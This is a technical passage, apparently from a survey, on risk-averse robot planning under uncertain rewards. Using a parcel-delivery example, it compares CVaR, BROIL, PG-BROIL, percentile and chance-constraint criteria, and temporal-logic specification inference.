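The top row matches the worst-case rule because H3 fills the whole worst 10%. The bottom row is the expected-value rule. The robot stays put if it considers less than the worst 12%, takes the detour between 12% and about 63%, and cuts the corner above that.

When the posterior is continuous, the tail average is simply the average of all returns up to a threshold, chosen so that a fraction 1−α of the probability lies below it. This doesn't work for a short list of hypotheses, because the threshold can fall in the middle of one. With α at 0.8, the threshold for the detour is 5. All its returns are 5 or less, so their average is 4.4, which is just the expected return. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, which works for any distribution:

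CVaR_α[X] = max_σ ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1−α) )

X is the policy's return, which is uncertain because the objective is uncertain. (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of σ, or 0 if it doesn't. For the detour with σ = 5, the shortfall is 6 with probability 0.10, so the result is 5 − 0.6/0.2 = 2, as in the table. Any other σ gives a lower result. The best σ is the percentile at the edge of the tail, which some planners maximise directly.

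### The tail average as a reweighted posterior

The tail average is also an ordinary expected value, calculated with different probabilities. If hypothesis i has probability pᵢ and the policy returns vᵢ under it, then

CVaR_α = min_q Σᵢ qᵢ·vᵢ, where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/(1−α) and Σᵢ qᵢ = 1

The tail average is the lowest expected return an opponent could produce by changing the posterior, if they may multiply each probability by at most 1/(1−α). The opponent does this by giving the worst hypothesis as much probability as the limit allows, then the next worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. This selects the worst fraction 1−α of the original posterior and scales it up.

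With α at 0.8, a hypothesis's probability can increase by at most a factor of 5. H3's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.50, H2's becomes 0.50, and H1's falls to 0. Crossing the patch then has an expected return of 0.5×4 + 0.5×(−40) = −18.

The limit on how far the opponent can raise a probability is the tail average's main advantage over the worst-case rule. If someone adds a disastrous hypothesis with a probability of one in a million, the opponent can raise that probability only to five in a million, so the hypothesis hardly matters unless its losses are in the hundreds of thousands. Splitting H1 into variants has no effect. Drawing more reward functions from the posterior makes the tail average more accurate, whereas under the worst-case rule it makes the robot more cautious.

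The reweighting depends on the policy, because different policies can have different worst hypotheses. In the red and blue tile example, the opponent raises the probability of w₁ if the robot crosses the red tile and of w₂ if it crosses the blue one. The robot therefore can't replace the posterior with a single average reward, as it can under the expected-value rule. It can also raise the tail average by choosing at random between the two paths. Randomising gains nothing in the parcel example, because every route does at least as well under H1 as under H2, and at least as well under H2 as under H3.

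### Adding the average back

A robot that maximises the tail average ignores everything outside the tail. Brown and colleagues warn that this can lead to absurd caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), maximises a blend:

λ·E[v(π, R)] + (1−λ)·CVaR_α[v(π, R)]

R is the unknown reward function, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. At λ = 1 the robot follows the expected-value rule, and at λ = 0 it follows the tail-average rule.

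In the parcel example, with the tail set to the worst 20%, cutting the corner scores 5.5λ − 2(1−λ) and the detour scores 4.4λ + 2(1−λ). The robot takes the detour when λ is below about 0.78 and cuts the corner when λ is above it. At the switching point, the blend equals an expected value with the probability of H3 raised from 0.10 to about 0.19. If the tail is the worst 10% instead, the robot would stay at home if it considered only the tail average, but λ = 0.2 is enough for it to take the detour. It cuts the corner only when λ is above 0.89.

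So the user has to choose two numbers that have no obvious correct values. The blend also has the same problem with the independence condition, since any λ below 1 leaves some weight on the tail.

### Solving the blend as a linear program

For problems with a limited number of states and known transitions, Brown and colleagues turn the blend into a linear program. The trick is to choose visit frequencies instead of actions. Let u(s, a) be the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The program is

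maximise λ·Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ + (1−λ)·[σ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ/(1−α)]

subject to

- vᵢ = Σ u(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a), summed over all states and actions, which makes vᵢ the return under reward function rᵢ;
- zᵢ ≥ σ − vᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0, which makes zᵢ the shortfall below σ;
- u(s, a) ≥ 0, and for every state s, Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ·Σ P(s | s′, a′)·u(s′, a′), where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′.

The last condition keeps the frequencies physically possible. The robot can be in a state only if it started there, with probability p₀(s), or arrived from another state. The shortfalls need no further condition, because a larger zᵢ lowers the score and the solver therefore makes each one as small as it can. (The version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign in front of the shortfalls. This must be a misprint, since the solver could then raise the score without limit.)

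Once the solver has found the frequencies u(s, a), the robot's policy is to take action a in state s with probability u(s, a) / Σₐ′ u(s, a′).

The program is linear, so a standard solver finds the best policy in polynomial time. The solver works with the return of the whole policy, so the worst hypotheses stay the same across states, unlike in the stepwise planner for inverse reward design. Solving the program for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. That doesn't include computing the posterior, which usually requires solving a planning problem repeatedly for different rewards.

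### Return compared with a demonstrator

The same program can replace the return v(π, R) with v(π, R) − v(π_E, R), the robot's margin over a demonstrator's policy π_E under the same reward function. If the robot has only a few demonstrations, it estimates the demonstrator's return from the average features in those demonstrations.

Suppose a demonstrator cut the corner, with the parcel posterior unchanged to isolate the effect. The detour's margins are −3 under H1, −1 under H2 and 9 under H3. Its worst 20% now lies entirely within H1 and averages −3. Cutting the corner has a margin of 0 under every hypothesis, so the robot copies the demonstrator, although it would take the detour if it used absolute returns. The choices differ only because of the tail term. In the average term, the demonstrator's return is the same constant for every policy, so margins and absolute returns lead to the same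 choice at λ = 1.

In one experiment, Brown and colleagues found a case where the two versions disagree about which route is cautious. They built a grid of white and red cells with unknown rewards and an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration reached the exit over white cells only, and it did not show what to do from the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set α to 0.95, so the tail was the worst 100.

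At λ = 1 the robot took the shortcut through red. The version with margins avoided red completely at λ = 0 and crossed it more readily as λ rose, while the version with absolute returns still crossed one red cell at λ = 0. Some of the sampled rewards penalize white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, so a long path over white has a low return under them. The demonstrator was penalized for white cells too, so most of this penalty drops out of the margins. A person who expects a cautious robot to stay off unfamiliar ground would get that from margins but not necessarily from absolute returns.

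Both versions had much better returns across the posterior than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and a linear-programming form of Syed and Schapire's method. These two methods are designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts, which here led to highly random policies that were often slow to reach the exit. The setup favoured the blend, though, because the grid was designed to show its benefits and returns were measured on the same posterior that the blend had optimised against.

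In the other experiment, a factory machine ages through four states, and in each one the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so the planner used 2,000 reward functions drawn from a prior. With α at 0.99, the tail was the worst 20 of these.

At λ = 1 the policy never replaced anything. At λ = 0 it replaced parts with some probability in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Intermediate values greatly improved the worst outcomes with only a small loss in average return. Randomising helps because leaving parts in place leads to very large losses under some sampled rewards, while replacing them is expensive under others. Randomising is also easier to defend here than in the example with the coloured tiles, since a factory with many machines can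 replace parts in a fixed share of them and get the average. The experiment shows that the program finds the trade-off it was designed to find, given the prior, but not whether the prior describes real machines.

### Training a policy by gradient steps

A linear program needs a list of all states and the probability of every transition. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has neither. Javed and colleagues therefore adapted policy-gradient training, which improves a policy in small steps by making actions that worked well more likely. Their method, PG-BROIL, starts with N reward functions from the posterior and repeats these steps:

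1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under each of the N reward functions. The average score under reward function rᵢ is an estimate of vᵢ.
3. Find the threshold σ*. The quantity that CVaR maximises is made of straight segments that meet at the values vᵢ, so it is enough to try each vᵢ as σ and keep the best.
4. For each action in the batch, calculate its advantage Aᵢ under each reward function, meaning how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state.
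5. Combine the advantages into one weight for the action, and adjust the policy so that actions with high weights become more likely.

The weight in step 5 is

w = Σᵢ P(rᵢ)·Aᵢ·[λ + (1−λ)/(1−α)·1(vᵢ ≤ σ*)]

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every reward function counts with weight λ, and those under which the policy currently does badly get an extra (1−λ)/(1−α). At λ = 1, this is ordinary training on the average reward. The method needs no more experience than ordinary training, because it scores the same trajectories N times.

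Training can become unstable when λ is close to 0, and Javed and colleagues suspect that the on-off condition in the formula is the cause. To see how this can happen in the parcel example, suppose that α is 0.8, λ is 0 and the robot currently takes the detour. Its returns under H1 and H2 are both 5, so noise in the estimates decides which one looks lower. The lower estimate becomes the threshold, and the formula counts the entire probability of that hypothesis.

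If the hypothesis at the boundary of the tail is H1, the robot's gain of 3 from cutting the corner gets a weight of 2.75 and the loss of 9 under H3 gets a weight of 0.5, so the update pushes the robot towards the corner. If it is H2, the gain is 1 with a weight of 1.75, so the update pushes the robot away. Only 0.10 of either hypothesis's probability belongs in the tail, so the correct weight is 0.5. With that weight, the update would push the robot away from the corner in both cases. The error shrinks when there are many reward functions with small probabilities. Javed and colleagues got similar results with the entropic risk measure, a smooth alternative without the on-off condition, so the condition may not be the only cause.

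### Tests with a known prior

Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a distribution over rewards directly, in three tasks. In CartPole, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, and the reward was the cart's position multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 0.2. The left side of the track gave a higher reward on average than the centre, which was safe, but a lower reward in the worst case. In a navigation task, a small robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a region of uncertain value. In Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm had to reach a target near a region that was probably good to enter but might be bad.

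In all three, a lower λ made the agent more cautious. The navigating robot went straight through the grey region at high λ, partly avoided it at 0.45 and almost entirely avoided it at low values, which made its path longer. But the policy trained at λ = 0 had both a worse average and a worse tail than the one trained at 0.2. Training at λ = 0 optimizes only the tail, so the worse tail is a failure of training.

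The formula printed for the navigation reward has the wrong sign. It subtracts a number b whenever the robot is in the grey region, and b is −500 or −40 with probability 0.05 each, 0 with probability 0.2, 40 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.4. Subtracting b would give the region an average reward of −5 and an occasional reward of 500. The text instead describes a region with an average reward of 5 and a small chance of a large penalty. The robot's behaviour fits the text, so anyone who reproduces the experiment should add b.

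In these tasks, the tail average is also just the lowest return, because the worst hypothesis is at least as probable as the whole tail. In the navigation task α was 0.96, so the tail was the worst 4%, and the worst hypothesis has a probability of 5%. CartPole had a tail of 5% and seven equally likely hypotheses, and in Reacher the tail and the worst hypothesis are both 10%. The experiments therefore test a blend of the expected-value and worst-case rules, and don't test the tail average separately. For α of 0.8 or less, λ made little or no difference to the behaviour.

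### Tests with demonstrations

In the other tests, the agent had to infer the reward from preferences between pairs of demonstrations. Javed and colleagues stated these preferences themselves for one task, TrashBot, and derived them from the true reward or the game score for the other two, Reacher and Boxing. They computed a posterior with an existing method, Bayesian REX, and kept 20 reward functions from it. They compared PG-BROIL with training on the posterior's mean reward (the expected-value rule), training on a single best-fitting reward, and three methods that imitate the demonstrations.

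| Task | Measure | PG-BROIL | Mean reward | Single best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | Pieces of trash collected | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| TrashBot | Steps in the grey border | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reacher | Steps in the uncertain region | 1.7 | 13.5 | 28.4 |
| Reacher | Steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 | 16.8 |

TrashBot is meant to pick up trash in a white area and keep out of the grey border around it. It had only three preferences to learn from, and in all of them the better demonstration also stayed in the white area. The mean reward therefore gave being in the white area about as much value as picking up trash, and the robot drifted around collecting little. Several of the 20 reward functions gave the white area a negative value. The blend gives these functions more weight, so the robot couldn't do well just by staying in the white area, and it collected more trash.

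One imitation method in this test is also risk-averse, but about chance outcomes under a single reward, and it collected 1.1 pieces of trash, the fewest of all. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar gap when the uncertainty was about the environment. Agents had to plan a route from recorded data in which one hazardous cell appeared only a few times. An agent that minimised tail risk using its best estimate of the crash probability still drove into the hazard while the data on it were scarce. Another agent, which applied the same rule to a whole set of plausible crash probabilities, avoided the hazard throughout. A risk-averse rule protects an agent only against the kinds of uncertainty it is given.

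In Reacher, none of the demonstrations entered the uncertain region, which sometimes lay between the arm and the target in the test. The region's weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the posterior. Its mean was positive, so the arm trained on the mean reward entered the region. The demonstrations gave no evidence for either sign, so the mean should have been near zero, and its sign may just reflect the small sample. In Boxing, an Atari game, the agent's score is the number of hits it lands minus the number it takes. PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while the best of the other five methods scored 1.7. The mean reward rewarded landing hits but did not account for the danger of being hit.

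The differences are large, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Javed and colleagues used ten random seeds (independent training runs) for TrashBot and only three for each of the other two tasks. They report the λ that gave the best results for TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3), and they used 0.15 for Reacher. These values differ widely, and a user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ by looking at the results.

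The appendix also has a second set of TrashBot figures for the same amount of training, with 9.2 pieces of trash and 2.04 steps in the grey border. These figures still show an advantage in collecting trash but not in avoiding the border, where the mean-reward method spent only 1.2 steps. With 20 reward functions and α at 0.95, the tail in TrashBot was again a single reward function. In the other two tasks it was two.

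### Subtracting standard deviations

A simpler way to be cautious is to subtract a multiple of the return's standard deviation from its average. For a bell-shaped posterior, this is the same as a tail average. For example, subtracting two standard deviations gives the average of about the worst 6% of returns.

This is the rule that sent the learner of Bajgar and colleagues round the unknown tile in the first section. Their method, Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), makes the necessary posterior much cheaper to compute. It trains a neural network to output a bell-shaped distribution over optimal Q-values, where a Q-value is the return from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards. The reward then follows from the Q-values in one step:

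R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ·E[max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Going the other way, from rewards to Q-values, would require solving a planning problem for every candidate reward.

On the parcel table, the mean minus two standard deviations is −26.2 for crossing, −5.0 for the corner, 0.8 for the detour and 0 for staying put, so the robot takes the detour. But the parcel returns are not bell-shaped, and the rule penalizes unusually high returns as well as low ones. If only the detour's return under H1 changed, from 5 to 20, its average would rise to 12.65 and its standard deviation from 1.8 to 8.3. Its score would fall to −3.9, so this improvement would make the robot stay put. The detour's tail average for the worst 20% would still be 2.

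Bajgar and colleagues also compared planning for the mean return with planning for the worst 10% of outcomes on 100 random grid worlds of 64 cells, with five short demonstrations in each. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. They computed the posterior in three ways to separate its effect from that of the planning rule. ValueWalk samples the exact posterior but is too slow for large problems, and QVIRL approximates it closely. AVRIL, an older method, is overconfident, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time.

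| Posterior | Planning for | Return under the true reward | Average return over the exact posterior | Worst 10% of the exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | worst 10% | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

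With the exact posterior, caution lowered the average return by 4.4 points and raised the tail return by 2.2, and both changes are smaller than the standard error. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised the tail by 0.7. QVIRL matches the centre of the posterior better than its tail, and the cautious planner relies on the tail. Caution made a large difference only with AVRIL, where it improved every measure, but the policy still performed far worse than the others.

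Random grid worlds are a mild test, because their rewards are bell-shaped and no cell is like H3. Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on larger problems, including two Atari games from raw pixels, but planned only for the mean in those.

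## Requiring success with a set probability

A person who hears that the average return over the worst 20% of the probability is 2 still doesn't know what to expect. A chance constraint is easier to understand. Somebody fixes an acceptable failure probability δ, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest return y that it can promise:

maximise y over policies π, subject to P(v(π, R) ≥ y) ≥ 1−δ

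R is again the unknown reward function, and the probability is taken over its posterior. The highest return that a policy achieves with probability at least 1 − δ is the δ-percentile of its return, known in finance as the value at risk. Researchers therefore often call the rule the percentile criterion.

In the parcel example with δ = 0.10, the robot can leave out H3, which has a probability of exactly 0.10. For each action, it can then promise the lower of the returns under H1 and H2, which is 4 for crossing, 6 for the corner, 5 for the detour and 0 for staying put. The robot cuts the corner (B) and promises 6. With δ = 0.05, it can't leave out any hypothesis, so it stays put (D) and promises 0, as under the worst-case rule.

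The robot's choice changes abruptly with δ. It stays put at δ = 0.099, cuts the corner from 0.10, and crosses the patch from 0.45. It never takes the detour. Splitting H1 into variants doesn't change the choice, because the rule adds up their probabilities.

### The case for a failure rate

The guarantee is useful in itself because, unlike an expected value, it can show that a policy might do badly. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) points out that if the guaranteed return is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or choose another method before they deploy anything.

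Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, illustrate this with flights from Shreveport to Puerto Rico. One route takes 12 hours 21 minutes on average, but has an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. The other has a 99% chance of taking less than 16 hours 19 minutes. Someone with an important meeting can choose between these without knowing any decision theory. The uncertainty here is about delays, but a guarantee can take the same form when the uncertainty is about the traveller's objective.

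The user can also fix the promise and let the robot optimise something else. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) minimise expected cost subject to a limit on the probability that a second cost reaches some threshold. Suppose the parcel robot must achieve a return of at least −1 with a probability of at least 0.95, and maximises its expected return within that limit. Only the detour and staying put qualify, and the robot takes the detour because its expected return is higher, 4.4 against 0. Under the pure percentile rule with the same δ, the robot stays at home, because that rule maximises only the promise, and staying at home raises it from −1 to 0.

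A probability guarantee can also apply to regret. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1−δ under the reward posterior. In the parcel table, the smallest possible ε is 2 when δ = 0.10, and both crossing and cutting the corner achieve it. When δ = 0.05, the smallest possible ε is 5, and only the detour achieves it.

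### Why the policy is hard to compute

To find the highest return it can guarantee with probability 1 − δ, the robot has to choose which reward functions to ignore. It then maximizes its worst-case return over the rest, which is a linear program if it knows the transitions. Choosing is difficult because there can be so many options. With 100 equally likely reward functions and δ = 0.05, the robot can ignore any five, and there are about 75 million sets of five.

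*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) handles a finite list of scenarios with mixed-integer programs, which combine ordinary variables with yes-or-no ones. If only the rewards are uncertain, the program can be

maximise y, subject to vᵢ ≥ y − M·bᵢ for every i, and Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ ≤ δ

Here vᵢ is the return under reward function i, and M is a number large enough to cancel the requirement. Setting bᵢ to 1 drops the requirement for reward function i and counts pᵢ toward the allowed probability of failure. The visit frequencies satisfy the same conditions as in the program for the tail average. Solvers often handle such problems, but the running time can grow very quickly with the number of scenarios.

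There is probably no fast method that works in general. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) treats uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions separately. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the problem is NP-hard in both cases for general distributions.

The survey also describes a result by Chen and Bowling that helps explain why the tail average is easier. They consider rules that take a weighted average of all the percentiles of the return. If the weights never increase from worse percentiles to better ones, and a few technical conditions hold, a planner can approximate the best policy in polynomial time when the rewards are uncertain. The tail average meets the condition on the weights because it gives equal weight to every percentile in the tail and none to the rest. The percentile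 criterion doesn't meet it, because it gives all its weight to the δ-percentile and none to anything worse. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that the percentile criterion is hard.

Chen and Bowling's own rule draws N hypotheses from the posterior, keeps the k hypotheses under which the policy does worst, and picks one of them at random. With N = 10 and k = 1, the average result in the parcel example is 1.1 for the detour, 0 for staying put and −4.4 for the corner, so the robot takes the detour.

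### Gaussian rewards

Delage and Mannor found an important exception. Suppose the rewards of all state-action pairs have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with means r̄ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how uncertain each reward is and how the uncertainties move together. Let u be the list of visit frequencies of a policy. Its return is the sum of the uncertain rewards, each multiplied by a fixed number from u, so the return is Gaussian too. Its mean is r̄·u and its standard deviation is √(uᵀΣu). A Gaussian variable falls more than z standard deviations below its mean with a known probability, so the best promise for the policy is

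r̄·u − z·√(uᵀΣu)

The multiplier z depends only on δ. It is 1.28 for δ = 0.10, 1.64 for 0.05 and 2.33 for 0.01. At δ = 0.5 it is 0, so the rule maximises the expected return.

Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, write the problem in this form and note that it is a second-order cone program, which extends a linear program to allow limits on the length of a vector. Commercial solvers handle such programs efficiently. δ must be at most 0.5 for this formulation. Above that, z is negative and the planner would seek out uncertainty.

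The covariance matters because a robot can reduce its risk by crossing several kinds of ground with unrelated weights. Suppose each kind of unfamiliar ground has a weight with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. A uniform route crosses four squares of one kind, and a mixed route crosses one square each of four unrelated kinds. Both have a mean return of −4, but the standard deviation is 8 for the uniform route, where one unknown weight counts four times, and 4 for the mixed route. With δ = 0.05, the uniform route returns at least −17.2 with 95% probability and the mixed route at least −10.6, so the robot takes the mixed route. The expected-value rule would rank the two equally.

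For a Gaussian return, the percentile and the tail average both equal the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so the two rules differ only in their settings. The returns in the parcel example are not Gaussian. Applying the Gaussian formula there with δ = 0.05 gives the detour the highest promised return, 1.4. But the detour returns −1 under H3, so it falls short of 1.4 with probability 0.10, twice the stated rate. With δ = 0.10, the formula still picks the detour, with a promised return of 2.1, although the corner returns at least 6 with probability at least 0.90.

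Ruan and colleagues object that the formula needs the exact distribution, which nobody has. They require the plan to succeed with the set probability under every distribution within a set distance of the estimated one. If the estimate is Gaussian or has a similar shape, their problem is equivalent to the original with a smaller δ.

A similar correction appears in the training of language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a model to be helpful while penalising both the average and the standard deviation of its responses' costs, with a multiplier that depends on δ, and then runs a safety test. The uncertainty is about the responses' costs, not about which objective is right.

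### Approximation by a worst case

Most of the approximations concern uncertain transitions with known rewards, so they don't apply directly to the parcel robot. Behzadian and colleagues use robust Markov decision processes, in which an opponent picks the worst transition probabilities from a given set. They build a set that contains the true transition probabilities with probability at least 1−δ, and find the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. The policy's true return is then at least its worst-case return with probability at least 1−δ.

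The guarantee is valid for any such set, but it is weak if the set is badly shaped. In their example, an action leads to one of three states, with uncertain probabilities and rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. With δ = 0.2, a standard set guarantees only −0.06. A set of about the same size, but narrower in the direction that affects the return, guarantees 0.16. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even sets improved in this way can give sub-optimal policies.

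For uncertain rewards, the corresponding method is to pick a set of hypotheses with enough total probability and apply the worst-case rule to that set. In the parcel example with δ = 0.45, using H1 and H2 gives a promise of 6. That promise is valid, but H1 alone has enough probability, and using only H1 would give a promise of 10 for crossing the patch.

Uncertain transitions are harder because planning against the opponent's best choice is NP-hard, unless the set lets the opponent choose separately for each state and action. Allowing separate choices introduces the same pessimism as in the stepwise planner for inverse reward design. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) studied which rules for handling uncertain transitions let a planner work backwards state by state. Under fairly general conditions,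 they found just three such rules among those that depend only on the distribution of the return: the worst case, the best case and the average. Even maximising the average is NP-hard when the transitions are fixed but unknown, whereas with unknown rewards the robot can plan for the average reward.

### What the promise leaves out

Suppose that cutting the corner returns −1,000 under H3 instead of −10. With δ = 0.10, the promise is still 6, so the robot still cuts the corner. Under the expected-value rule, the robot would switch to the detour, because the expected return of cutting the corner falls from 5.5 to −93.5.

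The rule can even favour a harmful route, as long as the harm falls in the excluded part. A new route that returned 8.1 under H1, 6.1 under H2 and −1,000,000 under H3 would replace the corner, because its worst return outside the excluded part is 6.1.

Ignoring the severity of failures is sometimes reasonable. Chow and colleagues recommend a chance constraint when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. It also helps when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes are. At δ = 0.10, the robot chooses the corner whether a ruined seedling loses it 10 points or 1,000.

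Ruan and colleagues also show that a percentile is easier to estimate than a tail average. They simulated a choice between two actions whose rewards had the same heavy-tailed distribution, except that one was shifted upwards. With 1,000 samples of each, comparing the 10th percentiles identified the better action more often than comparing the tail averages, and the gap widened as the tails became heavier. The percentile is more reliable because it ignores the extreme outcomes, but those may be the ones that matter.

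One reply is to make δ smaller, although in the parcel example that means returning to the worst-case rule. A very small δ also requires many samples. If the robot draws 1,000 reward functions and δ is 0.001, the guarantee depends on the second-worst of them.

Another option is to limit the tail as well. Chow and colleagues also solve a version that limits the tail average of a cost. If the parcel robot had to keep its average return over the worst 10% at −5 or better, only the detour and staying put would qualify, and the highest return it could promise at δ = 0.10 would be the detour's 5. The result is the same whether the corner returns −10 or −1,000 under H3.

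Moldovan and Abbeel include the tail in the promise itself. They minimise

min over θ > 0 of θ·log E[exp(J/θ)] − θ·log δ

where J is the total cost. The cost reaches this number with a probability of at most δ, and the exponential gives large costs a heavy weight. The price is that the promise can be very pessimistic. Taking J as the negative of the return in the parcel table and δ = 0.10, the number is the worst-case cost of each action, so the robot stays at home.

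A limit on the tail can also be imposed during training. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) train language models on new tasks while protecting their behaviour on a set of safety examples. They require that no more than 5% of these examples get worse by more than a threshold τ, so the probability is over examples, not objectives. Gradient training can't use a count of violations, because small changes to the model usually leave the count unchanged. They therefore replace the count with the average of max(1 + β(Δ−τ), 0), where Δ is how much an example has got worse. With their settings of τ = 0.1 and β = 10, this is 10·max(Δ, 0). Training therefore limits the average deterioration to 0.005, counting improvements as zero, and one very bad example can reach this limit by itself. Their method consistently did better than seven earlier ones, but the chance constraint alone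 can't explain this, since the limit they enforced is also a kind of average.

The most direct reply is to add a separate limit on catastrophes. A user might accept a 10% chance that a delivery returns less than 5, but only a 0.1% chance that it returns less than −100. If the corner returns −1,000 under H3, it breaks the stricter limit and the robot takes the detour. *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2023) distinguishes, for random rewards, between requiring each limit to hold separately and requiring them to hold together. The difference matters because two requirements that each have a 5% chance of failing can fail under different hypotheses, so the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 10%.

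Somebody also has to decide where a catastrophe begins. With the line at −100, a route that returns −99 under H3 satisfies both limits.

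## Planning with uncertain temporal logic specifications

Some objectives have a clear criterion for success. For example, if a bowl has to stand on a plate, a robot that puts the bowl down first has failed, and we don't need to measure how badly. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for expressing such requirements.

### Writing a requirement as a formula

LTL starts from statements that are true or false at each step of a run, such as "the bowl is in its place". Below, *bowl*, *plate* and *fork* stand for statements like this. Besides the ordinary ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), the logic has four operators that refer to time:

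| Operator | Meaning | Example at the table |
|---|---|---|
| X a | a is true at the next step | X *plate*: the plate is in place one step from now |
| F a | a is true at some point | F *bowl*: the bowl arrives sooner or later |
| G a | a is true at every step | G ¬*fork*: the fork never goes on the table |
| a U b | b becomes true at some point, and a is true until then | ¬*bowl* U *plate*: the plate arrives, and there is no bowl before it does |

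A reward function that scores single states has trouble with the last example. The finished table looks the same whichever piece came first, so a reward for the finished table is the same for correct and incorrect runs. An engineer could instead penalise the state in which the bowl is on the table without the plate, but this works only because tableware stays where the robot puts it. If a delivery robot has to visit the office before the warehouse, its state in the warehouse is the same whether or not it has been to the office. Researchers call such objectives non-Markovian because the score depends on the history of the run as well as its current state. The usual remedy is to add a memory to the state.

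### From demonstrations to a posterior over formulas

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, recorded six people setting a table with up to eight pieces, 71 times in all. The large plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl, but the other pieces could go down at any time. Each candidate formula was a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause could require that something is always true, that a piece is eventually in place, or that one piece comes before another.

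To apply Bayes' rule, they needed the probability of a demonstration under each formula, but they had no model of how people set tables, so they used the number of clauses instead. The N clauses of a formula can be true or false in 2^N combinations, and a demonstration that makes all N true favours the formula in proportion to 2^N. If two formulas both fit a demonstration and one has an extra clause, the demonstration doubles the odds of the longer formula relative to the other. After 30 such demonstrations, those odds have grown by a factor of about a billion.

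This helps the robot find real requirements, but it also picks up the demonstrators' habits. The most likely formula from all 71 demonstrations required the fork to go down before the spoon, although nobody had asked for this and four of the demonstrations did the opposite. The paper classifies such orders as "extra" rather than incorrect, because a robot that obeys them still sets the table correctly but has fewer ways to do it.

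Counting clauses ignores what the demonstrator could have done instead. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to formulas, so its estimate depends on the environment's dynamics. The obvious algorithm takes time exponential in the length of a run, but a compact encoding of the planning problem makes the time polynomial.

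### Four criteria

It is clear what satisfying one formula means. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, Shah and colleagues proposed four answers to what satisfying a posterior over formulas could mean. Let s(ξ, φ) be 1 if the run ξ satisfies the formula φ and −1 if it doesn't, and let P(φ) be the probability of φ. The robot maximises a score J(ξ):

- **Most likely:** J(ξ) = s(ξ, φ*), where φ* is the formula with the highest probability.
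- **Maximum coverage:** J(ξ) = Σ s(ξ, φ), summed over all formulas that have any probability.
- **Minimum regret:** J(ξ) = Σ P(φ)·s(ξ, φ), summed over the same formulas.
- **Chance constrained:** J(ξ) = Σ P(φ)·s(ξ, φ), summed only over the likeliest formulas. The robot adds formulas in order of probability until their total reaches 1−δ, and drops the others.

"Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)" suggests maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, and minimum regret when the formulas come from demonstrations. If a few formulas have most of the probability, the most-likely and chance-constrained criteria require less computation.

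The name "minimum regret" is misleading, because this is the expected-value rule. If the formulas that a run satisfies have a total probability of p, the run's score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the robot maximises the probability that it satisfies the true formula. The name is defensible because this also minimises average regret, but the rule is different from minimax regret.

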